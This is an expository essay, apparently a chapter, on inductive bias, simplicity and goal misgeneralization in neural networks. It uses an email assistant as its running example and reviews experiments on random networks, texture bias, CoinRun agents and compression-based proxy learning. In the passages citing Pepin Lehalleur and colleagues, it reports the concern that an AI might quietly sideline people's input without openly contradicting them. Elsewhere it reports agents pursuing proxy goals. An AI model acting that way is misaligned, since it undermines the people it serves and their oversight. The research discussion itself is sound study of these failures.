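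So speaking of "the intended concept" presupposes agreement about the cases that will actually come up. The experiments suggest that people strongly agree about which hypotheses to ignore. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 leave 96 other numbers undecided, so 2⁹⁶ sets of numbers fit them, yet Tenenbaum's volunteers overwhelmingly followed the same rule on the numbers they rated. A machine with a similar bias would easily reject "except 32" and grue. People agree less when two sensible rules compete, as with shape and material, although choosing between them takes only one bit of information. An assistant with an ordinary human bias would therefore probably keep the bank's warning, but for the school newsletter it would still need to know whether this owner has children.

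## Do neural networks favor simple functions?

Tenenbaum picked the concepts in his number-game model by hand, so anyone can see its inductive bias. Most systems that learn from examples today are neural networks, and their designers never write the bias down. Researchers have to measure it, and many describe it as a preference for simple functions. That description can cover three separate claims. There is strong evidence that networks have a simplicity bias, decent but incomplete evidence that this bias explains why they do well on new cases resembling their training data, and weak evidence that it leads them to the concepts people have in mind.

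### Drawing networks at random

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of small units. Adjustable numbers called *parameters* determine how strongly each unit affects the next layer. The parameters start out random. Training changes them, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which takes many small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on a few examples.

An untrained network already computes some function, because it gives an answer for every input. Many parameter settings give exactly the same answers, and some functions have far more settings than others. So one can measure a network's bias before it sees any example, by drawing its parameters at random many times and recording how often each function appears:

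P(f) = share of random parameter settings that produce the function f

Chris Mingard and three colleagues did this for functions of seven yes/no inputs in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. This is like an email assistant seeing seven facts about each message instead of three, which makes 2⁷ = 128 kinds of message and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. The researchers drew 10⁸ parameter settings for a fully connected network (every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer) with ten layers of 40 units each. A network of this size can express every rule. If all the rules were equally probable, 10⁸ draws would almost certainly never produce the same rule twice.

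To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each input in a fixed order, and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on the same idea as file compression. This measure is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and like any such measure, it depends on how the functions are described. Other measures gave similar results.

In the standard setting, the probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity K:

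P(f) ≈ 2^−K(f)

This has the same form as the Solomonoff prior, although nobody built it into the network. The explanation may also be similar. A short program can be padded in many ways without changing its output, and a simple function presumably requires specific values for only some of the parameters, so the others can vary.

### A bias that is too weak

Even a steep fall in probability might not be enough to make simple functions common, because there are so few of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the probability of drawing some function of that complexity is about

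P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^−K = 1

up to a constant that is the same for every K. The two effects cancel, and the experiment did find a nearly flat distribution over levels of complexity. The balance is delicate. If the probability of a function fell as 2^−0.9K instead, P(K) would grow as 2^0.1K. Functions of complexity 120 would then, as a group, be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

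Mingard's group weakened the bias on purpose. They used units whose response curve is the hyperbolic tangent, for which the bias depends on how widely the random parameters spread. At a standard deviation of 1, the network behaves normally. At 8, it is in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar messages can easily get unrelated answers. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions outnumber simple ones by more than that, so the chaotic network was far more likely to produce a complex function. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, remarks that such a weakened bias might still qualify as Occam's razor.

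The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. A learner that picked at random from the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit did no better than chance. On simple targets, the normal network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The function the normal network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the chaotic network typically found more complex functions.

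In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. When they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, the random learner made steadily more errors, but the normal network's error hardly changed because it rarely found the complex solutions that the higher limit allowed.

The chaotic setting is artificial, and networks with the more common rectified linear units (ReLU) keep nearly the same bias however widely the parameters spread. The setting is useful because it lets researchers vary the simplicity bias. Earlier studies had found the bias but could not vary it, so some other property of networks could have explained their good performance. Changing the spread could also affect training in other ways, so the researchers checked whether they could predict the results from untrained networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits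 m randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so a function that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The researchers combined these probabilities with the frequencies from the untrained networks and predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' solutions would be, for both settings and several training set sizes.

The support is less direct for larger problems, because the researchers could not repeat the full calculation at that size. On handwritten digits and small color photographs, networks with more layers or a wider spread of starting parameters generalized worse, as the Boolean experiments would suggest. For the digits, the researchers also showed that a wider spread made complex functions more common among untrained networks.

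### Does training follow the random draws?

Developers don't train networks by drawing parameters until some setting happens to fit, which would take far too long. SGD could in principle have a bias of its own that overrides the one in the random draws. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

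- P_B(f | S), the probability of getting f from a random draw, counting only draws that fit S;
- P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training from a random start ends at f.

To estimate the second probability, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment and recorded how each one labeled a set of test cases. To estimate the first, P_B, they used Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The two probabilities agreed closely for several types of network, several variants of SGD, and data that included images and movie reviews. Among functions that fit the training set, P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found one of the tiny group with the highest P_B. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's bias comes mainly from the way its parameters map to functions,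 and that SGD makes smaller corrections that depend on choices such as the step size and the number of examples per step.

Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences between trained networks and Bayesian ones when it approximated networks of finite width by random sampling. Other researchers credit SGD with much of the bias. For simple linear models with more parameters than examples, SGD provably picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters out of all those that fit. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would act like a random sampler if the noise in its steps had the right overall strength and were equally strong in every direction and at every point. There is no obvious reason for real training to meet that condition exactly, so the close match in the experiments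 is an empirical finding that may not extend to every network.

The disagreement matters more for teaching intent than for average accuracy. Two probabilities can appear to match on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude and still differ by a factor of 10 for a particular function. A difference of that size hardly affects whether a network avoids the vast number of absurd rules. But it can decide between "delete newsletters" and "delete mail from senders never answered" if both are among the most probable rules. The corrections that Mingard and colleagues call second-order may therefore determine which sensible rule a network learns.

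It is also unclear how far this applies to large language models. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of the untrained network.

### From simple to good

Networks have a simplicity bias, at least in the settings where researchers have measured it, and weakening it made small networks generalize worse on simple targets. That doesn't settle whether the bias explains their success in general. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a preliminary paper from August 2026, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that explaining the success of networks by their simplicity bias leaves out a step.

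They start from a puzzle called *benign interpolation*: large networks fit their training data perfectly, including any noise in it, and still do well on new data. Classical learning theory cannot account for this. Its guarantees, like the earlier bound for the mailbox, require the learner to choose from a limited class of rules or to give up some fit for simplicity. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can fit an image collection almost perfectly even with random labels, so the set of functions that training can reach is enormous. If 10% of labels are unavoidably wrong, a network that fits all of its training labels has a training error of zero and an error of at least 10% on new labels, so no bound on the difference between the two can fall below ten percentage points, however many examples there are.

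The usual explanation has three steps. Researchers identify a bias that selects among the functions that fit the data, such as a preference for small parameters or smooth functions, then call it a bias toward simplicity, and finally assume that such a bias helps generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical theorems connect good generalization to the size, or more exactly the flexibility, of a whole class of rules, so a small class of complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual functions, and they know of no comparable theorem connecting this to generalization. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

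A possible counterexample is a family of bounds that give useful guarantees for individual compressible networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand. The guarantee therefore relies on the same assumption about the data that needs support.

They consider some ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping. Another is to assume that people collect, sort and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to assume simplicity only for particular kinds of problem. The second seems plausible for a mailbox, where senders, mail software and the owner all sort messages into a few recognizable kinds. But it covers only data that resembles what people have already organized, so it gives little assurance about behavior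 after a distribution shift.

Their criticism seems right about the theory, but it is less damaging to the Boolean experiments. Mingard's group attribute good performance to a simplicity bias together with structured data, and they show that the bias gives little benefit on complex targets. Their experiments therefore support the claim that a simplicity bias helps when the target is simple by the same measure. It remains unexplained why the data people care about should so often meet that condition.

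### When the simpler solution wins despite its errors

The experiments so far considered only functions that fit every example. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, also covers solutions that make some errors. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior covers every parameter setting. A "solution" in this theory is a region of similar settings around a particularly good one. With many examples, each solution has an approximate cost of

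nL + λ log n

and its probability is proportional to e^−cost. Here n is the number of examples and log is the natural logarithm. L is the average error per example, measured as minus the log of the probability that the solution gives to the right answer. λ is the solution's effective complexity.

Roughly, λ measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. Suppose a parameter w has its best value at zero. If the extra error grows as w², it stays below a small amount ε as long as w is within ε^(1/2) of zero. If it grows as w⁴, w can be anywhere in the wider range within ε^(1/4) of zero. If w doesn't affect the error, it can take any value. These cases add 1/2, 1/4 and 0 to λ. With n examples, the learner can detect extra error per example only down to about 1/n, so the share of parameter settings it can't tell apart from the best is about (1/n)^λ. The negative log of that share is λ log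 n, the second term of the cost.

Suppose a simpler solution has an L 0.001 higher and a λ 10 lower than an accurate one. Its error term is then 0.001n larger, and its complexity term is 10 log n smaller. The simpler solution is favored while n / log n is below 10/0.001 = 10,000, which holds until about 117,000 examples.

| Examples | Extra cost of errors | Saving on complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
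| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | about 10³⁵ to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 110,000 | 110 | 116.1 | about 440 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 125,000 | 125 | 117.4 | about 2,100 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122.1 | about 10³⁴ to 1 for the accurate solution |

The switch is abrupt, although the formula leaves out smaller terms that would blur the exact crossing point. An email assistant could easily have a difference of 0.001. The simpler solution might match the accurate one on everything except one message in 4,600, such as a fraud warning, where it gives the right answer a probability of only 1%. The ideal learner would stop favoring the solution that deletes fraud warnings only after about 117,000 messages, when the owner would already have labeled about 25 of those warnings "keep".

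If the examples include no fraud warnings, both solutions have the same L, so the switch never happens and the simpler one's advantage keeps growing with n. This is consistent with the earlier result that examples can't change the odds between hypotheses that predict them equally well, because that result compared two fixed rules. Here, each solution is a region in which most settings fit slightly less well than the best one, and additional examples eliminate a larger share of a narrow region than of a broad one.

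In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to attempts to teach AI systems human values. They imagine a developer who provides a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together specify exactly one way of behaving. Acting on all of it may require accurate representations of many rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler, and training could find it and perhaps stay there. The problem goes beyond underdetermination, because even though the training data may identify the intended behavior as the unique best solution, a learner with a finite number of examples can still prefer a simplistic substitute. They add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which gives up accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

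They also worry about patterns that are pervasive in real data but that nobody wants a system to adopt. In one of their examples, an AI learns that people make comparatively poor decisions, so it might sideline their input without openly contradicting them.

The theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that SGD does not necessarily find the settings such a learner considers most probable. They cite one experiment in which training behaved similarly. Small networks resembling language models learned a regression task, and training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ before moving to a more accurate one with a higher λ. But the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized the training tasks. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the simpler solution is usually worse.

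Their argument also works only if the simplistic substitute has the lower λ. That is plausible for a network trained from scratch. But a network that already has a detailed model of people might need only a small adjustment to use it, just as the approval rule was short for a mail program that could refer to a model of its owner. Nobody has measured λ for "what the owner would approve" and its alternatives in a large language model. Training could go wrong in this way even with very good examples, but the argument doesn't establish how often it does.

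### Simplicity on unfamiliar images

Researchers can test whether more simplicity brings a network closer to the concepts people want by varying the bias and seeing how well the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, did this with CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They strengthened or weakened the bias by smoothing the units' responses in two models and by rescaling signals between layers in a third. They measured simplicity by a model's sensitivity to coarse features of an image relative to its sensitivity to fine detail.

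Chang and colleagues then trained the models further on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A stronger simplicity bias helped on newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on one set from 90.2% to 92.3%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the best strength of the bias was different. For the larger ResNet-101, a slightly stronger bias raised the score on unfamiliar data from 27.5 to 30.9, but strengthening it a little more lowered the score to 27.8. The third model, which had the strongest simplicity bias to begin with, did best on average when they weakened that bias.

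Adversarial attacks, which change an image very slightly to make a model misclassify it, mostly gave the opposite result. Under one standard attack, ResNet-50 classified 41.2% of images correctly at its original setting and 26.6% with a much stronger simplicity bias. Weakening the bias raised the third model's accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the right amount of simplicity depends on the task and the model.

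A person would pass both tests, recognizing a cat in a newly collected photograph and after a change too small to notice. A stronger simplicity bias moved ResNet-50 closer to human judgment on the first test but further from it on the second, so more simplicity does not reliably mean more human-like generalization. The evidence is limited because several of the gains are small and "simple" here means something different from a compressible string of answers or a low λ.

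### From simple to intended

An easy solution to a hard problem may be a warning sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that Occam's razor is sensible in general, but argues that problems such as vision, which took millions of years to evolve, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple solution that appears to work, even on test data held back from training, probably relies on superficial features that will fail elsewhere. The paper suggests checking for this by training a small network on the task. If the small network can solve it, the data probably contain a shortcut. This check would flag the tank photos in the folk tale, because a very small network can tell bright pictures from dim ones.

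People and neural networks share some of their bias. Feldman's volunteers found concepts with short formulas easier to learn, and random networks produce functions with short descriptions more often. Both biases make a learner unlikely to arrive at a rule full of arbitrary exceptions. But an owner's exceptions may not be arbitrary. If she deletes newsletters except for school closures, appeals from one charity and anything that mentions her daughter, each exception makes her rule longer. In the seven-input experiments, the normal network usually learned a function simpler than the target after seeing half of all the cases. A network that did the same with this owner's rule could well miss some of her exceptions.

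A simplicity bias may not favor either of two equally complex rules. Suppose two of the assistant's seven inputs are "is a newsletter" and "sender never answered". A standard fully connected network draws the parameters for all its inputs from the same distribution, so swapping these two inputs doesn't change the probability of any draw. The rules "delete newsletters" and "delete mail from senders never answered" are therefore equally probable. The original 20 messages don't favor either rule, because both facts are true of every message. SGD doesn't favor one on average either, because for every random start that leads to the newsletter rule, an equally probable start with the two inputs' parameters swapped leads to the never-answered rule.

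Such a perfect tie is rare in real networks. One feature is usually much easier than another to extract from inputs such as the text of an email or the pixels of an image. This can strongly favor one rule, but how easily a network can extract a feature need not be related to whether the person who chose the examples had it in mind.

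## Which rule does a network learn when two rules fit its training data?

To find out which of two rules a network learns, researchers train it on cases where the rules agree and test it on cases where they differ. One is the intended rule, and the other is a *proxy*, an unintended rule or goal that agrees with the intended one on the training cases. For the email assistant, the training cases could be a month of mail in which every newsletter came from a sender the owner had never answered, and everything else came from people she had answered. The test then needs only two messages, a newsletter from someone she has answered and the bank's warning. An assistant that deletes the newsletter and keeps the warning has learned the newsletter rule, and one that does the reverse has learned the never-answered rule.

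### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment of this type used photographs. An object's shape and surface texture normally go together, so a network can learn to name objects from either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another. They made 1,280 images in 16 categories, including a cat covered in elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

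Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

The training photographs partly explain this. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. So a network could do much of the task without putting an outline together. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of its decisions on the original conflict images, which shows that the same architecture can learn either rule.

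### What the conflict images measured

More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) disputed what these scores mean in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network's score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet networks choose freely among all their labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble with the textures. Their agreement on them was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

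Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on repainted images does, without changing the network.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. They smoothed images to weaken texture, and cut them into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy on the smoothed images but only 28% on the shuffled ones. People kept 98% on the smoothed images and 76% on the shuffled ones. Burgert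 and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

Their method also has problems. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling adds artificial edges, and some networks may have been trained on similar distortions. But together the criticisms weaken the original interpretation. The 2018 experiment still shows that people and networks respond very differently to the same conflicting images, but it is less convincing evidence that the networks had learned to rely on texture, because a test can show that a network missed the intended rule without identifying the rule it learned instead.

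### Coins, cheese and keys

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, strengthening the actions that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used simple video games to show that such an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are correct. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, the agent competently pursues a proxy for the intended goal when conditions differ from those in training (a distribution shift).

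In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Run to the end" could mean "keep moving right" or "get to the wall". An experiment separated these by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 trials, so it was apparently just moving right. The training method also uses a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it went through. The critic and the component that chooses the agent's actions had learned different proxies from the same levels.

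The same thing happened in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. After the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Following either color or shape would have worked in training. Young English-speaking children have a shape bias, so they might well have chosen the line.

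In a game with keys and chests, opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key made sense. They then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

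### When a proxy can win

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the distribution shift. Otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and fails when the environment changes. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not after the shift. These conditions are easy to meet, because most real tasks call for varied training and contain many proxies. But an agent can meet both and still learn the intended goal, so Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

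Langosco and colleagues' formal definition distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent is following a mechanical rule that only reacts to what is in front of it. If the goal explanation is more probable and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They checked this on simulated paths in a grid. The calculated probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those that led straight to the goal's old location and 0.07 for those that mostly wandered.

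Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any kind of learner. If two functions both do well on the training data but differ on new cases, the learner's inductive biases and random effects such as the starting parameters determine which one training produces. They note that this framework shows the intended and unintended outcomes are both possible but doesn't predict which will occur, though they expect inductive bias to make one much more likely. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise states only that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals *may* produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

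The examples also don't show how often this happens, because Shah and colleagues designed many of theirs to fail, as they acknowledge. Some of their agents did learn the intended goal. In one game, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one version on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, though not as consistently as an agent pursuing only shields would have. Its goal was somewhere between the intended one and the proxy. A version trained on 100-step episodes had experience without monsters, and it switched to apples as intended.

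### Paying for a rule and its mistakes

A theory that predicts which rule wins would be more useful. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose one based on data compression. For N labeled images, it adds the length of a rule to the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

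If the rule gives the right label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a coin flip costs 1 bit. The theory predicts that a network learns the rule with the lowest total cost. The description is a fixed cost, while the cost of the labels grows with N. A crude rule can therefore win when there are few examples, and a more accurate one overtakes it at

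N* = extra bits to describe the accurate rule / bits it saves per label

This resembles the trade-off in singular learning theory, except that there the cost of complexity also grows slowly with the number of examples.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. They colored each digit red or green, and in one experiment the color indicated the right answer for 75% of the images, while the digit's shape always did. Encoding the answers then takes 0.81 bits per label using color alone, and no bits using a rule that reads the digits perfectly. If the digit rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the color rule (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description after about 1,230 images. If the color were right 98% of the time, the color rule would need only 0.14 bits per label, and the digit rule would need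 about 7,070 images to give the shorter total.

If the color were always right, the digit rule would save nothing and would never win. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position, although it learned from rewards, which this formula doesn't cover. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere.

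The theory also needs a number for the cost of describing a rule. Marty and colleagues got it by training networks on special versions of the data in which only one feature predicted the label, because they had shuffled the others. A network that hasn't yet learned the feature wastes bits on each new label, and the total waste is the cost of the rule:

cost of the rule ≈ Σ (bits for each label when it arrives − bits for the same label after training)

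For example, if a network uses 1 extra bit on each of the first 100 labels, 0.2 extra bits on each of the next 500 and none after that, the complexity of its rule is 200 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it quickly.

Marty and colleagues then trained new networks on many different amounts of the mixed images. To find out which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy the network lost. In the color experiment, networks relied on color when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many. They also varied how reliable and how complex the features were. Across all these settings, the amount of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted.

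The theory matched the networks less closely near the switch. It predicts an abrupt change, but the networks changed gradually, probably because a network can rely partly on each feature. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and handled only simple images.

### When more data does harm

In the color experiment, the intended rule was the more complex one, so more data helped. Marty and colleagues also built a case in which the intended rule was the simpler one. They gave a random 15% of the digits wrong labels, so the digit's shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Half of the images used one color code and half used the reverse, which made color useless by itself. But the last column of pixels in each image contained one of 100 patterns, and each pattern appeared with only one code. A network that memorized all the patterns could tell which code applied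 and then read the label from the color without error.

The digit rule takes 0.61 bits per label here, and the pattern rule takes none. If memorizing the patterns took 5,000 extra bits (another invented figure), the pattern rule would take fewer bits in total after about 8,200 images. The trained networks switched in the same direction, relying mostly on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the patterns when they had more. The pattern rule is better on the training data and on new data from the same source, but it can't predict the labels if the patterns change.

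The network therefore learns the intended rule only when the amount of training data falls within a certain range. With less data, it learns a simple shortcut, and with more, it can learn a complicated rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes help keep a network within the range. They add that a network already trained on varied data needs fewer examples to learn complex rules, because it has already learned part of what they require. That could apply to the intended rule or to its complicated alternatives.

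The colors in the experiment followed the images' labels, including the wrong ones, so the network that read the colors was also predicting the labeling errors. An assistant taught intent by examples could likewise learn its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the mailbox owner often deletes the wrong messages when she sorts her mail on her phone late at night. An assistant that sees the time and the device can match her record better by learning when she makes these mistakes. With enough mail, it would learn that rule despite the added complexity, and so predict what Steiner calls "the things the humans would give as examples" instead of what she meant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that even if every training label is correct, an agent may learn either to predict correct labels or to predict the labels a human engineer would give.

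### Networks that learned the intended rule

Some recent networks come much closer than those from 2018 to people's preference for shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs altered to imitate the development of human eyesight. The images started out blurred, with weak contrast and color, and became clearer over a simulated 25 years. A ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million photographs chose shape over texture 90% of the time on the conflict images, compared with 34% for the same network with ordinary training. A milder version chose shape 70% of the time and correctly named 65.0% of ordinary photographs, slightly more than the 63.0% for the network with ordinary training.

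When Lu and colleagues presented the same degrees of blur, contrast and color in random order rather than in stages, the networks based fewer decisions on shape. In the staged training, the preference for shape appeared early and stayed fairly stable as the images improved, even though sharp photographs contain texture that a network could use. So the order of the training images can change which rule a network learns, even when the labels stay the same.

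These percentages come from the disputed conflict images, but Lu and colleagues also tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes. Their most shape-oriented network recognized 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This confirms the shift toward shape, though people find such shapes easily.

Burgert and colleagues found an even closer match to people in a network not trained to favor shape. A version of CLIP, which learned by matching images with text, kept 75.8% of its accuracy on images with shuffled pieces, while people kept 76.3%. Modern training alone raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text directs a network toward the concepts people use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a different training objective made agents in grid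 worlds more likely to pursue the intended goal.

The intended rule isn't always about shape, either. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on color. Farmland looks like a texture from above, so a network with a strong bias toward shape could miss the intended rule there.

The successes should count as much as the failures, and they show that networks don't always learn the proxy. But they don't show that networks usually learn the intended rule. Researchers mostly got the successes by changing the training until networks no longer learned a known proxy, just as others got failures by choosing cases where networks were likely to learn one.

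### Were the proxies simpler?

To show that a network learned the proxy because it was simpler, someone has to measure the simplicity of both rules first and then see which one the network learns. People often explain these failures by the proxy's simplicity, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence that the proxy is simpler is that the network learned it.

The CoinRun experiments don't meet this standard. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn because they involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, but measured neither. The agent's two components learned different proxies from the same levels, even though they shared most of their network. A single ranking of rules by simplicity can't explain both, although "move right" does sound simpler than "get the coin". In the maze with the gem, "yellow" and "diagonal line" seem about equally simple.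 For the keys, Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy because it gave more frequent feedback, which is a different explanation from simplicity.

The texture experiments provide better evidence, because the patch network showed that local detail is enough to classify much of ImageNet, regardless of what ResNet-50 prefers. Local detail can therefore serve as a proxy, but this doesn't prove that it is simpler than shape. There is some evidence that shape is harder for ResNet-50, which reached only 79.0% when Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on repainted images, compared with 92.9% on ordinary ones. However, the random textures are also a distraction, so the difference doesn't only reflect how hard shape is to learn.

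Marty and colleagues come closest. They measured the cost of each rule on separate data, used those costs to predict when networks would switch, and then checked. The prediction could have failed, so the explanation isn't circular. But they used the same type of network to measure the costs and to run the contest, and they note that the cost depends on whatever prior knowledge the learner has. Their result is that the rules a network learns quickly on their own are the ones it tends to choose when several rules compete. It doesn't show that those rules are simple in any sense that is independent of the network. (The Lempel-Ziv measure in Mingard's experiments was independent in this way, but those experiments didn't set an intended rule against a proxy.)

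A designer may not need an independent measure, since she wants to know what her own network will do. But she does need to know which rules are competing and to have data in which each one varies separately. For the email assistant, she could measure the newsletter rule and the never-answered rule on any large collection of mail, because a short program can label messages by either rule. No such program exists for "delete whatever the owner would approve deleting". Only the owner can supply those labels, and an owner who labeled enough varied mail to measure that rule would also have labeled the messages on which it differs from the competing rules.

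## Do language models infer the rule that the author of the examples had in mind?

An image network or a game-playing agent usually starts from random parameters, so it knows nothing about people when it sees its first example. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing by then. It may have learned which rules people prefer, including which features they tend to mention and which exceptions they would find strange. If so, an email assistant built on a language model might look at 20 deleted newsletters and infer roughly the same rule that another person would.

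Testing whether language models infer the author's rule requires tasks with only a few examples, a record of that rule, and other rules that fit the same examples. Ahn and colleagues gave people colored-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) that meet all three conditions.

### What Chollet assumed about people

François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell holds one of ten symbols, usually displayed as colors, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A puzzle has just 3.3 demonstrations (before-and-after pairs of grids) on average, so a solver depends heavily on its bias. Chollet listed the assumptions he expected solvers to share, which he took from research on the knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early:

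- Cells that touch or share a color form an object, which continues to exist when something covers it and can affect other objects by contact.
- A change may serve a goal, such as reaching a target efficiently.
- Objects can be counted, compared and sorted, in quantities up to about ten.
- Lines, symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside something all matter.

There is also an unwritten convention that a simple combination of these ideas is a better answer than a complicated one. This is a simplicity bias in a language whose basic words are "object", "inside" and "largest". Chollet did not expect choosing the shortest program that fits the demonstrations to be enough.

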